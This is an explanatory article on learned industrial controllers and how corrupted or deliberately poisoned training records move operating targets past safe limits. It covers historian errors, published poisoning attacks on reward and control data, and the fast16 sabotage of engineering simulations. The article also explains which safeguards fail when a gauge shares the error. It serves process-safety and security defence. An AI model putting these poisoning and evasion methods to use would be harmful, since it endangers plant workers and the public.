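# Safe operating limits for learned industrial controllers trained on corrupted data

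## What does a learned industrial controller do, and what are safe operating limits?

A learned industrial controller is software that chooses control actions or operating targets for a plant using a rule or model fitted to data. Engineers used to write such rules by hand. Refineries, chemical works and data centres keep large archives of past measurements, and a controller fitted to such an archive can find cheaper ways of running the equipment than the staff had found. Errors in the archive also affect the controller. If a pressure gauge read low for a year, or somebody altered the stored readings, the controller may choose a pressure that the vessel cannot withstand. The subject draws on control engineering, machine learning, process safety and industrial security, which often use different words for the same thing.

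### From the valve to the setpoint

A plant's sensors measure process variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, and its valves, pumps and heaters change them. At the lowest level of control, a local loop compares a sensor's reading with a setpoint, the target value for that variable, and adjusts the valve, pump or heater until the difference, called the error, is small. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, call this level the regulatory layer. Most of its controllers are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which react to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

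The supervisory layer above picks the setpoints, such as how hot the reactor should run today given the price of electricity and the orders on the books. In many plants, operators still make these choices from experience, sometimes with the help of an optimisation program. A separate safety system, with its own sensors, fixed logic and valves, acts only when a variable passes a set value, and then it shuts the equipment down. Engineers call that shutdown a trip.

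Security specialists number the same layers by the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, puts field devices at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervision of a single process at level 2, and site-wide systems at level 3. Level 3 includes the historian, the database of a plant's past measurements. Business networks occupy levels 4 and 5. The agencies expect large language models mostly at the business levels, and predictive models fitted to numerical plant data at levels 0 to 3. Most of their examples at those lower levels involve monitoring or advising, such as spotting anomalies, forecasting maintenance, or recommending a change to an operator. The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without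 a human in the loop.

A learned controller that does act usually sits in the supervisory layer. Bloor and colleagues judge that reinforcement learning, the method described next, suits this layer when engineers understand the process well, because proven regulatory controllers below it still keep the process stable. For poorly understood processes, they see a case for learning the control rule directly from process data. Either way, a good local loop does not protect against a bad target, because it will hold a dangerous pressure as precisely as a safe one.

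### Three ways to build a controller from data

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of decisions. The state is the set of conditions at one moment, the action is whatever the controller changes, and the cost is a number charged after each step, for instance for energy used or for distance from a target. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. Bloor and colleagues illustrate this with a simple reactor whose state consists of a temperature and a concentration. If the controller chooses a high coolant flow at medium temperature, the reactor moves to low temperature with a probability of 90% and stays where it is with a probability of 10%. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the aim is to find the policy π with the lowest expected total cost:

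minimise E[ Σ φ(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1}) ] over π, subject to P(x_t ∈ X) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x_t is the state at time t, u_t the action, φ the cost of one step, X the set of permitted states, and δ the highest probability of leaving X that the engineers will tolerate. A temperature limit is one of the constraints that define X. Many algorithms enforce only the weaker condition that the constraints hold on average over many runs, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems.

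Ordinary reinforcement learning finds its policy by trying actions and observing the results, which few owners would permit on a live chemical unit. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of past records, without further contact with the plant. Each record holds a state, the action that followed, a reward that scores the result, and the next state. From these records, the algorithm estimates the total future reward of every action in every state, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. The main difficulty, as *HOFLON* (2025) explains, is distributional shift: the algorithm cannot accurately value combinations of state and action that never occurred in the records. If nobody ever ran the reactor at 210 °C, the estimate for 210 °C is a guess, and picking the highest estimate tends to favor guesses that are too optimistic. A family of conservative methods therefore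 lowers the estimated reward of actions missing from the data. This is a sensible precaution for unrecorded conditions, but it does little about incorrect records, because the algorithm treats them the same as correct ones.

Another design splits the work between a learned process model and an optimiser. The model predicts what the plant will do if the operating targets change. The optimiser, a search program, tries many combinations of targets on the model and keeps the cheapest one that stays within the limits. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system of this kind that cools Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors. Neural networks then predict energy use and temperatures under different possible actions, and the system sends the best permitted action back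 to the site. The model can also draw on sources other than plant records. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the German chemical company Evonik fitted its models to more than a million pre-calculated simulations and combined them with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates.

Data-driven predictive control skips the fitted model. Its best-known version is data-enabled predictive control, or DeePC, which *Economic data-enabled predictive control using machine learning* (2025) describes as a representation of the system based only on historical data. The engineer takes a recording of inputs (say, valve positions) and outputs (say, temperatures) and cuts it into overlapping windows. Each window has a short "past" part and a longer "future" part, and the windows stand side by side as the columns of a large table, a Hankel matrix.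 A theorem by Jan Willems and colleagues, the fundamental lemma, supplies the justification: for a linear system and a sufficiently varied recording, every trajectory that the system can follow is a weighted sum of those columns. The controller looks for a list of weights g that satisfies

U_p g = u_ini,  Y_p g = y_ini,  U_f g = u,  Y_f g = y

where U and Y hold the recorded inputs and outputs, the subscripts p and f mark their past and future parts, u_ini and y_ini are the latest live measurements, and u and y are the planned inputs and the predicted outputs. Many choices of g will match the recent past. The controller picks the one whose predicted future costs least within the limits, applies only the first planned input, takes new readings and solves the problem again.

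The method is attractive because an accurate model of a large nonlinear plant can be much harder to obtain than the operating data the plant already collects, according to *Fast-DeePC* (2026). *RDS-DeePC* (2025) reports that researchers have applied the method to power electronics, building climate control, vehicles and robots. In the same paper's example of the computing load, a recording of 5,000 samples yields about 4,000 windows, and a direct solution then takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ operations at every control step. Corrupted data affect the controller directly, because a wrong reading in the recording becomes a wrong entry in the matrix from which the controller computes every prediction.

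### The ladder of limits

"The limit" of a vessel or reactor can mean several values, which different people set using different evidence. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management rule requires owners of highly hazardous chemical processes to document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of deviating from them. Engineers arrange the other limits around these. The pressures in the table, given in bar, are for an invented vessel and only show the order of the limits.

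| Rung | Meaning | Who sets it | From what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal range (8–9 bar) | Where the plant runs on an ordinary day | Operations staff and process engineers | Product quality, running costs, past operation |
| Safe operating limit (10 bar) | The value beyond which operators must not run the plant on purpose | Process engineers, usually after a formal hazard study | Chemistry, equipment data, instrument error, time needed to respond |
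| Trip (11 bar) | The value at which the safety system shuts the equipment down | Safety-system engineers | How fast the pressure can rise, and how long sensor, logic and valve take to act |
| Relief or design limit (12 bar) | The value at which a relief valve opens, at or below the pressure for which the designer rated the vessel | The vessel's designer, under a pressure-vessel code | Material strength, wall thickness, pressure tests |

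The margin is the distance that engineers deliberately keep between a target and the safe operating limit. In this vessel, a setpoint of 8.8 bar leaves a margin of 1.2 bar. The gap between 10 and 11 bar gives an operator time to respond to an alarm, and the gap between 11 and 12 bar gives the shutdown time to take effect before the relief valve opens. Many variables also need a similar series of limits for low values, because too little flow through a furnace tube can overheat the metal and too low a level can ruin a pump.

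All of these rungs refer to the real pressure, but a controller has only the gauge reading. If the gauge reads 1.5 bar low, a loop that holds 8.8 bar on the screen is holding 10.3 bar in the vessel. The plant is then beyond its safe operating limit, but the display looks normal and the trip has not acted. A plant can also run beyond that limit for a long time without a visible accident, because the result of operating between the limit and the trip is often faster corrosion, metal fatigue or a reaction with less cooling in reserve. A record of no trips is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe.

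### How far such controllers are in use

Google's data centres are the best-known early example of a learned industrial controller. In 2016 the company introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to operators, and reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers later criticised this claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. By 2018 the system was applying the settings itself, subject to several layers of checks. Gamble and Gao reported that the improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, while the training set grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. These are the company's own figures, and it had deliberately restricted the system to a narrow operating range.

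Later trials reported smaller savings. Google, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane saved about 9% and 13% of energy in live experiments at two commercial sites, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which lists learning from offline data among the difficulties. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 report by Zhan and colleagues of 14–21% savings from offline reinforcement learning in a production data centre. These percentages can't be compared directly because the baselines differ, but the trials show that controllers trained on past records have run real cooling equipment.

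In closed-loop control, software acts without waiting for an operator's approval. The clearest recent case in chemical and gas processing is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in October 2025 that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal there. The company introduced the agents in three phases and reported initial reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power, with a detailed evaluation still under way. It trained them on a simulator of the plant rather than directly on data from the historian, but bad data can still affect a simulator if engineers tune it to plant measurements.

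Other recent projects did not go that far, or may not have. The petrochemical company Borouge completed a proof of concept for "autonomous operations" with Honeywell in a live plant at Ruwais, but WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) does not indicate whether the software wrote setpoints itself. At Evonik, operators review the model's recommendations before they adjust anything. Chemical Processing reports that daily steam use at one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after the company introduced the model's dashboard. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a real deployment at a research factory, but leaves offline learning from operating records to future work.

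Academic surveys list a few cases closer to training on historian data. Bloor and colleagues mention a controller for an industrial distillation column that its developers trained on historical operating data and then adjusted online. They also mention a controller for the flatness of rolled steel strip that learned from factory data without a simulator. They conclude that a gap persists between success in simulation and industrial deployment.

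Surveys of plant owners suggest that the practice may be spreading faster than its documentation. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveyed industrial organisations for *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) and presented the findings with OPSWAT, a security vendor. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% can send "data or commands" back to the control systems, usually through the cloud, and respondents were unsure about another 26%.

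The 26% is a share of operational deployments, not of all organisations, and "data or commands" covers more than setpoints. If the operational deployments all belong to the 37%, at most about one organisation in ten knows that its AI can write to its control systems. Counting every unsure answer as a yes raises that ceiling to about one in five. The unsure share is more troubling for anyone defending a plant, because an owner who does not know whether a path to the controller exists cannot have put limits on it. Help Net Security reports one explanation from the survey's author, that the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor each supply a part and none of them documents whether the whole system can send commands. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a similar gap in a separate vendor-sponsored survey on AI for plant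 cybersecurity, where only 11.9% of respondents had drawn up and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could reach the physical process, the safety systems or the running of the plant.

### Corrupted data and drift

Corrupted data are training records that misstate what the plant did. The causes are usually ordinary. A sensor fouls or loses its calibration; a technician fits a transmitter with a different range and nobody updates the scaling; two clocks disagree, so the historian records an effect before its cause; or an instrument fails and the historian keeps storing its last good value. Someone with access to the historian, or to the data path into it, can also change the readings on purpose. The learning algorithm receives the same wrong number whether the error is accidental or deliberate, and CISA covers both cases with the phrase "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning".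 Reserving "poisoning" for deliberate corruption is clearer, because only an attacker can choose which records to alter.

The effect of a data error depends heavily on whether the error is still present when the controller runs. Training-only corruption appears in the records but not in the live measurements, as when engineers replaced a bad gauge after the recording ended. Persistent corruption is the same error in both, as when the bad gauge is still on the vessel. With persistent corruption, the controller's predictions agree with its readings, and those readings may look normal.

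Drift also has two meanings in this literature. CISA uses "model drift" for a model's loss of accuracy as the plant changes and new data stop resembling the training data. For operating limits, the relevant meaning is narrower and refers to the gradual movement of the controller's chosen targets away from where correct data would have put them. A plant can drift in this sense while the model's measured accuracy stays excellent, if the measurements used to check the model contain the same error.

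The effect of corrupted data on the plant depends partly on the layer at which the controller acts. A supervisory controller trained on such data tends to set a steady but wrong target. The local loop then holds the pressure at 10.3 bar, and every trend on the operator's screen is flat. A controller that moves the valves itself can make the loop unstable. If the records understate how strongly a coolant valve affects temperature, for example, the controller will open the valve too far, overshoot, correct too far the other way, and swing the temperature through widening cycles until a valve reaches its limit or a protective trip activates. A supervisory controller can also cause swings if it changes its targets faster than the process can follow. Operators will usually notice an oscillation within minutes or hours, whereas a steady wrong target may stay in place for months.

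## How do bad training records move an operating target past a limit?

A pressure reading passes through several stages before it becomes a training record, and an error can enter at any of them. A sensor on the vessel produces a signal, which a transmitter turns into a number. The control system may filter that number or combine it with others. The historian stores some of the results, and years later an engineer extracts and cleans them. The stage where an error enters matters because the live controller normally uses the same sensor as the archive but never uses the engineer's cleaning script.

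### How plant records go wrong

Many errors start at the instrument. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide by refinery engineers and academics, describes pressure taps (the small openings that connect a gauge to the process) that clog in dirty or cold service and give wrong readings. Engineers may also have calibrated a sensor for conditions that no longer apply, and its accuracy can vary with the state of the process. A gauge that is accurate at 8 bar, where the plant usually runs, can therefore be wrong at 11. Ageing is harder to see than sudden failure. Laboratory instruments may drift slowly from the true value, and the error becomes apparent only when calibration sharply reduces it.

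A stuck value is the last good reading repeated after an instrument fails. It is hard to find in the historian, the plant's data archive, because a plant that runs steadily for days also produces nearly flat lines. Siang and colleagues advise engineers to check that each tag (a named signal in the historian) moves by more than its usual background noise. If the feed rate rises while a stuck pressure tag stays level, a model fitted to data from those hours will treat pressure as independent of feed rate.

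Historians also discard readings on purpose, to save storage. A common compression method, the swinging door, stores one reading and draws a narrow envelope around the trend that follows. The software drops new readings until one falls outside the envelope, then stores the last reading that fit and begins again. Later queries return values interpolated along straight lines between the stored points. Control Global describes investigators who found a ramp in archived readings while looking for the cause of a fault. When they limited the query to readings the historian had stored, the ramp disappeared.

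In *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) compressed three flow recordings from BP plants by increasing amounts. The average shifted slightly and the variance shrank, and they warned that the archive might misstate the size of a brief event. They proposed using data with caution if compression had reduced them no more than threefold, and rejecting the rest for this kind of analysis. In an archive from another company, Celanese Canada, only five of the 21 signals met that limit, and the worst had a compression factor of 93.8. Storage is now cheap and many plants have switched compression off, but Siang and colleagues point out that the older years of a long archive may still be affected.

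*The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (2025), by Saudi Aramco engineers Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, reports that when compression was too aggressive, the mean was off by 2.1%, the standard deviation was understated by 8%, and 35% of brief anomalies were missed. The signals were artificial, so these figures indicate the kind of damage better than its size in a real plant. On a temperature signal, three of the models tested, including plain linear regression, had smaller average errors after compression, apparently because the smoothed signal was easier to predict. (The paper gives the improvements as percentages well above 100, which a fall in error can't reach on the usual definition, so only the direction is usable.) A model can therefore score well on accuracy even when the archive has lost its peaks, which are the most useful data for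 a controller working close to a limit.

Misaligned clocks can make training records misleading even when every individual reading is correct. Plants buy equipment from several vendors, each with its own data system, and Siang and colleagues warn that unsynchronised clocks can invalidate an analysis of the whole plant. Suppose operators switch the feed between 80 and 90 tonnes per hour (t/h) every hour, and the pressure follows at once, moving between 10 and 11 bar. If the pressure clock runs 15 minutes late, a quarter of the records at each feed rate show the pressure for the other rate. The average recorded pressure is then 10.25 bar at the low feed and 10.75 bar at the high feed, so a model fitted to these records would estimate a rise of 0.5 bar when the true rise is 1.0 bar.

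Laboratory results cause similar trouble on a longer timescale because they arrive hours or days after sampling. Engineers have to match each result to the time of its sample, which in many plants depends on an operator flipping a switch at the right moment.

Unit errors range from obvious to nearly invisible. A pressure stored in pounds per square inch but read as bar is wrong by a factor of 14.5, which somebody will notice. Gauge pressure, measured relative to the surrounding air, and absolute pressure, measured relative to a vacuum, differ by only about 1 bar. If the records are in gauge pressure and the engineers wrote the limit in absolute pressure, the controller will treat the vessel as 1 bar further from its limit than it is. Labels can also mislead. According to Siang and colleagues, a tag that looks like a raw measurement may be a calculated value that somebody has filtered, clipped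 or spliced. If a pressure tag is clipped at 11 bar, the records will show 11 bar even when the pressure in the vessel was higher.

Finally, the archive may hold too few records near the limits. Continuous plants run at steady state by design, and Siang and colleagues repeat an old description of their archives as rich in data but poor in information. CISA also lists the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases among the problems of industrial data. Routine cleaning can make the shortage worse. A common rule deletes readings more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a vessel averages 8.5 bar with a standard deviation of 0.5, the rule deletes everything above 10 bar, including valid records of the conditions that are most important for training the controller. Siang and colleagues caution against applying such filters without looking at the underlying trend, because they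 can remove real process upsets as well as bad readings.

### Tampered files and falsified simulations

Someone who can write to the historian, or to the files extracted from it, can deliberately introduce any of these errors and confine them to the few records that determine the target.

Intruders can falsify the live readings that operators see. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that US agencies have tracked a group, which they believe is linked to Iran, attacking controllers in government facilities, water systems and energy since at least March 2026. The FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays. The article does not mention false values reaching a historian or a training set, so it is not evidence about learned controllers.

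Training data can also come from simulations, as it did for Evonik's models and for the agents at Aramco's Fadhili plant. Anyone able to falsify the simulations could mislead the controller without touching a plant record. *fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a precedent, sabotage code with core components from 2005 that altered the results of engineering calculations as the software ran. SentinelLABS found that three simulation packages, used for work such as crash testing, structural analysis and water modelling, best matched the code's targets. Symantec's follow-up, *Fast16*, confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, as a target and added another program, AUTODYN. Symantec concluded that the attackers were targeting nuclear weapons research. The code changed results only in certain kinds of run, so an ordinary test case would probably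 have given the correct result.

The usual way to check a suspect calculation is to repeat it on another computer. Fast16 spread to other machines on the same network, and SentinelLABS infers that the attackers wanted the second calculation to agree with the first.

It is unclear how well the deception worked. Help Net Security writes that engineers saw no sign of anything wrong, but Symantec considers the users' reaction unknown and thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, since the code altered single outputs without adjusting the values that depended on them. Symantec also found signs that the attackers had added support for an older version of the software after a newer one. The users may have gone back to the older version because their results looked odd, though Symantec offers this only as anecdotal evidence. Neither analysis connects fast16 to a learned controller, but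 the case is evidence that somebody could selectively falsify engineering simulations two decades ago, and that the operation stayed out of public view until 2026.

### From a wrong record to a wrong target

An invented vessel makes the next step easier to follow. Its pressure in bar depends on the feed rate f, in t/h:

p = 2 + 0.10 f

The safe operating limit is 12.0 bar, the trip is set at 13.0 bar, and the relief valve opens at 14.0 bar. More feed means more product, so the controller picks the highest feed rate whose predicted pressure is at most 11.7 bar, 0.3 bar below the limit. When trained on correct data, it picks 97 t/h.

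Bad records move the target past a limit most directly when they contain a biased constraint variable, the quantity that has the limit. If every pressure in the records is 0.4 bar too low, the model learns p = 1.6 + 0.10 f. The controller then picks 101 t/h, and the true pressure is 12.1 bar. A constant error in the records shifts the plant's pressure by the same amount, and the margin absorbs only the first 0.3 bar.

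The same thing happens with variables that nobody measures continuously. Plants often estimate product quality with a soft sensor, a model that infers it from temperatures, pressures and flows. Engineers correct the estimate by comparing it with the latest accepted laboratory result. If the operator accepts a bad result, the correction shifts the estimate in the wrong direction until a better result replaces it. Any model trained on data from that period learns the shifted estimates.

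In offline reinforcement learning, errors in the reward or penalty assigned to each record can also move the target past a limit. Engineers can teach the controller about a limit by subtracting a large penalty whenever the pressure exceeds 12.0 bar. If the program that assigns the penalties uses a gauge that reads low, some hours above the limit will carry no penalty and a high reward, because production was high. The algorithm then assigns a high value to high feed based on records that should have lowered that value. Deleting shutdown periods, a sensible step for many analyses, can have a similar effect if it also removes the minutes that led to a trip, because the archive then has no examples of high feed leading to a trip.

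A wrong process gain is harder to notice. The gain is the change in an output for each unit of change in an input, here 0.10 bar per t/h, and the late clock described earlier would halve the estimate. Feedback control can even reverse the estimate's sign. Siang and colleagues repeat a 1991 example from John MacGregor and colleagues about a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. Returning more condensed liquid, called reflux, to the top of the column makes the top product purer. But the controller and the operators increase the reflux whenever purity falls, so high reflux appears alongside low purity in the records. A model fitted naively to those records will predict that more reflux lowers purity.

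The same could happen with the vessel. Suppose operators cut the feed whenever warm weather weakens the cooling and the pressure climbs. The archive would then contain many hours of high pressure at low feed, and a model fitted carelessly to it could predict that adding feed lowers pressure. A controller using that model would respond to high pressure by adding feed. These data are not strictly corrupted, because every reading is accurate, so testing the gauges won't reveal the problem. To find it, an engineer has to know which loops were in automatic at the time, or run a test in which someone deliberately changes the feed.

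Extrapolation can also move the target past a limit, even when every reading is correct. Suppose the archive stops at 90 t/h and, above this rate, the real pressure rises by 0.15 bar per t/h because a downstream pipe begins to restrict the flow. A straight line fitted to the records still predicts 11.7 bar at 97 t/h, but the true pressure there is 12.05 bar. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem with actions that are not in the records, and a controller that seeks the highest feed rate encounters it whenever operators ran the plant cautiously in the past.

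### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

A model used only for forecasting makes errors in both directions, and many of them do little harm. An optimiser uses the same model differently. In the vessel, profit rises with feed all the way up, so the best target lies on the constraint, at whatever feed the model associates with 11.7 bar. Process optimisation often works this way, since the cheapest or most productive point tends to be where some limit stops further improvement. The true pressure at the chosen target is then

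p_true = 11.7 + e

where e is the amount by which the model understates the pressure at that feed. The plant passes its safe operating limit when e exceeds 0.3 bar. Errors elsewhere in the model don't affect this result.

Now suppose the records are correct up to 90 t/h, where the pressure is 11.0 bar, but contain only half the true pressure rise above that rate. The model learns a slope of 0.05 bar per t/h there. It predicts 11.7 bar at 104 t/h, and the controller picks that feed. The true pressure is 12.4 bar, which is above the safe operating limit but below the trip.

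At the correct target of 97 t/h, the model's error was only 0.35 bar. The optimiser then moved the plant in the direction in which the error grows, and at 104 t/h it is 0.7 bar, twice as large. The outcome depends steeply on how much of the rise is missing:

| Share of the true rise above 90 t/h in the records | Feed chosen (t/h) | True pressure (bar) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 11.7 | Inside the limit |
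| 70% | 100 | 12.0 | At the limit |
| 50% | 104 | 12.4 | Beyond the limit, no trip |
| 35% | 110 | 13.0 | At the trip |
| None (stuck gauge) | No maximum | Rises with feed | Another constraint, or the trip, has to stop the increase |

These shares are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured effects of poisoning, but they show why average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. If 5% of the records are spread evenly between 90 and 97 t/h and the others are correct, the model with half the rise has an average error of less than 0.01 bar over the whole archive, so it would pass almost any accuracy test.

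Model errors can push the target past the limit even when they average zero, because the optimiser tends to select settings whose pressure the model underestimates. Suppose the controller can choose between ten combinations of temperature and catalyst that all produce the same pressure at a given feed. The model's errors for the ten are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. The controller picks the combination with the lowest predicted pressure, since it appears to leave the most room for more feed. On average, that prediction is about 0.31 bar too low, which uses up the whole margin. With a hundred combinations, the figure is about 0.50 bar. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Giving a controller more variables to adjust makes it worse, because there are more combinations to choose from.

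Records that overstate the pressure are safer for the vessel than records that understate it. They make the controller keep the feed too low, and someone may eventually ask why the plant is losing production. When the records understate the pressure, production rises, so nobody has a reason to inspect the gauge.

### Whether the live gauge shares the error

The controller has now set the feed to 104 t/h, and the true pressure is 12.4 bar. What the plant's staff can learn from their instruments depends on where half of the pressure rise was lost.

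With training-only corruption, the gauge is accurate but the training records are wrong, perhaps because a calculation in the historian compressed the high values or someone edited the extracted file. The live gauge reads 12.4 bar against a prediction of 11.7, so the residual, the difference between prediction and reading, is 0.7 bar. With persistent corruption, the gauge registers only half of any rise above 11.0 bar, as it did throughout the recording. At the same true pressure of 12.4 bar, it reads 11.7, which matches the prediction, so the residual is zero and the operator's screen shows no deviation from the plan.

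The vessel is under the same stress in both cases, but some of the usual defences work in only one of them:

| Defence | Training-only corruption | Persistent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the prediction with the live gauge | Finds a gap of 0.7 bar | Finds no gap |
| Cut the feed when the live gauge passes 12.0 bar | Acts, because the gauge reads 12.4 | Does not act, because the gauge reads 11.7 |
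| Retrain on new readings | Can gradually correct the model | Repeats the error |
| Trip at 13.0 bar, using the same gauge | Acts at a true 13.0 bar | Acts at a true 15.0 bar, above the relief setting |
| Second gauge with a separate connection to the vessel | Reads 12.4 bar | Reads 12.4 bar and disagrees with the first |
| Fixed cap of 97 t/h from an engineering calculation | Holds the pressure at 11.7 bar | Holds the pressure at 11.7 bar |

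The first three defences compare something with the live gauge, so they are only as reliable as the gauge. The trip on a shared gauge is the most dangerous defence, because an owner may count it as a separate safeguard when the same fault has already disabled it. The last two defences rely on information that the fault did not affect.

The source of an error is a reasonable first guide to its type. Plugged taps and poor calibration usually persist until a technician repairs the instrument, while compression, misaligned clocks, conversion mistakes during export and excessive data cleaning tend to affect only the training records. But some controllers take their live inputs from the historian's calculated tags, so a clipped or wrongly scaled tag affects both the training records and the live inputs. A repair also turns a persistent error into a training-only one, and a controller that seemed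 accurate for years suddenly stops matching its instruments. Staff may wrongly blame the new gauge. An attacker who can reach both the archive and the live signal can cause either type of error.

A residual of 0.7 bar doesn't establish whether the model or the gauge is wrong, and by the time it appears at 104 t/h, the vessel is already over its limit. If the controller raises the feed in small steps, a smaller residual appears earlier. At 97 t/h the model predicts 11.35 bar while a sound gauge reads 11.7, so the staff can see a gap of 0.35 bar before the vessel has passed 12.0. Raising the feed slowly doesn't reveal a persistent error, and the staff then need a measurement that does not share the fault. Two gauges on the same plugged tap will give matching readings, much as two infected computers would have given matching simulation results.

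## How much corruption does it take?

The errors in the vessel example were invented. Since 2019, researchers have corrupted the training data of working learning algorithms and measured the effects, mostly in simulation and mostly with deliberate changes. Some report the share of records they altered and the size of each change. Others report the total change across the file, usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is hard to interpret without the same figure for the original data. All the controller experiments below corrupted only the training data.

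### Small changes to rewards and recordings

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied a learner that estimates the plant's behaviour and the reward for each action from a fixed file, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker knew the file and the learning method but could change only the rewards. The authors proved that this is enough to produce any policy the attacker wants, provided that states and actions are finite in number and every combination appears in the file. They also bounded the smallest total change that will do it:

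½(1 − γ) Δ √n ≤ smallest change ≤ ½(1 + γ) Δ √T

T is the total number of records, n is the number for the least-recorded combination of state and action, and γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one. Δ measures how much worse the attacker's policy looks on correct data than the best policy. A policy almost as good as the best one therefore takes little corruption to induce. The lower bound also falls when some conditions appear only a few times in the file, as conditions near a limit do in most plant archives.

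One control example used a simulated vehicle with a linear-quadratic regulator, a controller that minimises the squared distance from a target plus the squared effort of getting there. Trained on 400 correct records, the controller drove the vehicle to the origin, but altering the rewards in those records made it drive to a point one unit away. The total change to the rewards was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, or about 0.65%. In two tasks where an agent crosses a grid, diverting it onto another route took larger changes, about 12% and 3%.

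The vehicle result most closely resembles a wrong setpoint. The attack shifted a constant offset but left the feedback gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation, practically the same. On a plant, that would look like a well-tuned loop holding the wrong pressure.

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, altered recorded inputs and outputs instead of rewards. Their plant was a simulated flexible transmission, a standard test case for digital controllers. The design method, virtual reference feedback tuning, fits a controller directly to one recording, here of 512 samples, so that the finished control loop behaves like a reference model chosen by the engineer. The attacker knew what the method minimises but had no model of the plant. The table gives the share of 512 simulations in which the loop was unstable, for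 a recording of a brief step and for one in which the input varied randomly throughout.

| Recording | Inputs changed by up to | Outputs changed by up to 1% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5% | 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief step | 10% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 13.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Brief step | 20% | 47.1% | 29.7% | 19.8% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Varied input | 10% | 0% | 0% | 34.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Varied input | 20% | 0% | 1.8% | 54.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

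With the varied input, instability goes from rare to usual as the change in the outputs grows from about 2% to 5%. With the brief step and the larger input change, instability becomes less common as the outputs change more. This is probably because the attack was meant to make the controller fit its design goal badly, and a controller that fits badly can still be stable. These results don't support a rule such as "below 5% is harmless".

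The varied recording led to the most unstable loops in the simulations. This is puzzling because Russo and Proutiere derived a bound under which varied data make the controller's parameters harder to move. Control engineers prefer varied data because they determine those parameters more precisely, but Russo and Proutiere leave open whether such informative data also help the attacker.

When the attacker changed only the outputs, almost no loop became unstable (one in 512 in one setting, none in the others). But these tests changed the outputs by at most 5.7%, so they don't establish that a trustworthy log of valve commands is enough protection. A later result shows what larger output changes can do even when the inputs are untouched.

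### A proof that covers every stabilising controller

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proved that an attacker who can rewrite the stored states can make every controller designed from them fail. The attacker doesn't need a model of the plant or knowledge of the design method, as long as that method produces a controller that stabilises the plant the records describe. The proof assumes a linear plant, a sufficiently varied recording, measurements of every state, and a controller that multiplies those measurements by fixed gains.

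The argument is short. A linear plant has modes, patterns of deviation that each multiply by a fixed factor λ from one sample to the next. If the magnitude of λ is below 1, the deviation dies out, and if it is above 1, the deviation grows. The altered records describe an apparent plant whose factors all differ from the real ones by the same number δ. The shift survives when a controller is connected, so for every mode of the controlled plant

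λ_apparent = λ_real + δ

The design method guarantees that every apparent factor has a magnitude below 1, so every real factor has a magnitude above |δ| − 1. If |δ| is 2 or more, every mode of the real plant grows, whichever stabilising controller the engineer chose.

Digge and colleagues tested this on a linear model of a batch reactor with four states and two inputs, using a recording of 15 samples and a shift of −2. The design program returned a controller that stabilised the reactor as it appeared in the corrupted data, but the real one diverged exponentially. The result held with moderate measurement noise, although stronger noise required a larger shift.

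### Would an engineer notice?

A shift of 2 is very large for most processes. If a temperature deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size at every sample, a shift of δ = −2 changes the recorded factor to −1.1, so the deviation appears to change sign and grow by 10% at every sample. With δ = 2, the recorded factor is 2.9, and the deviation appears to nearly triple each time. A shift of 2 in either direction makes any stable plant look unstable, because it turns a factor with a magnitude below 1 into one with a magnitude above 1. Anyone who has watched the plant settle by itself after a disturbance should reject such a recording.

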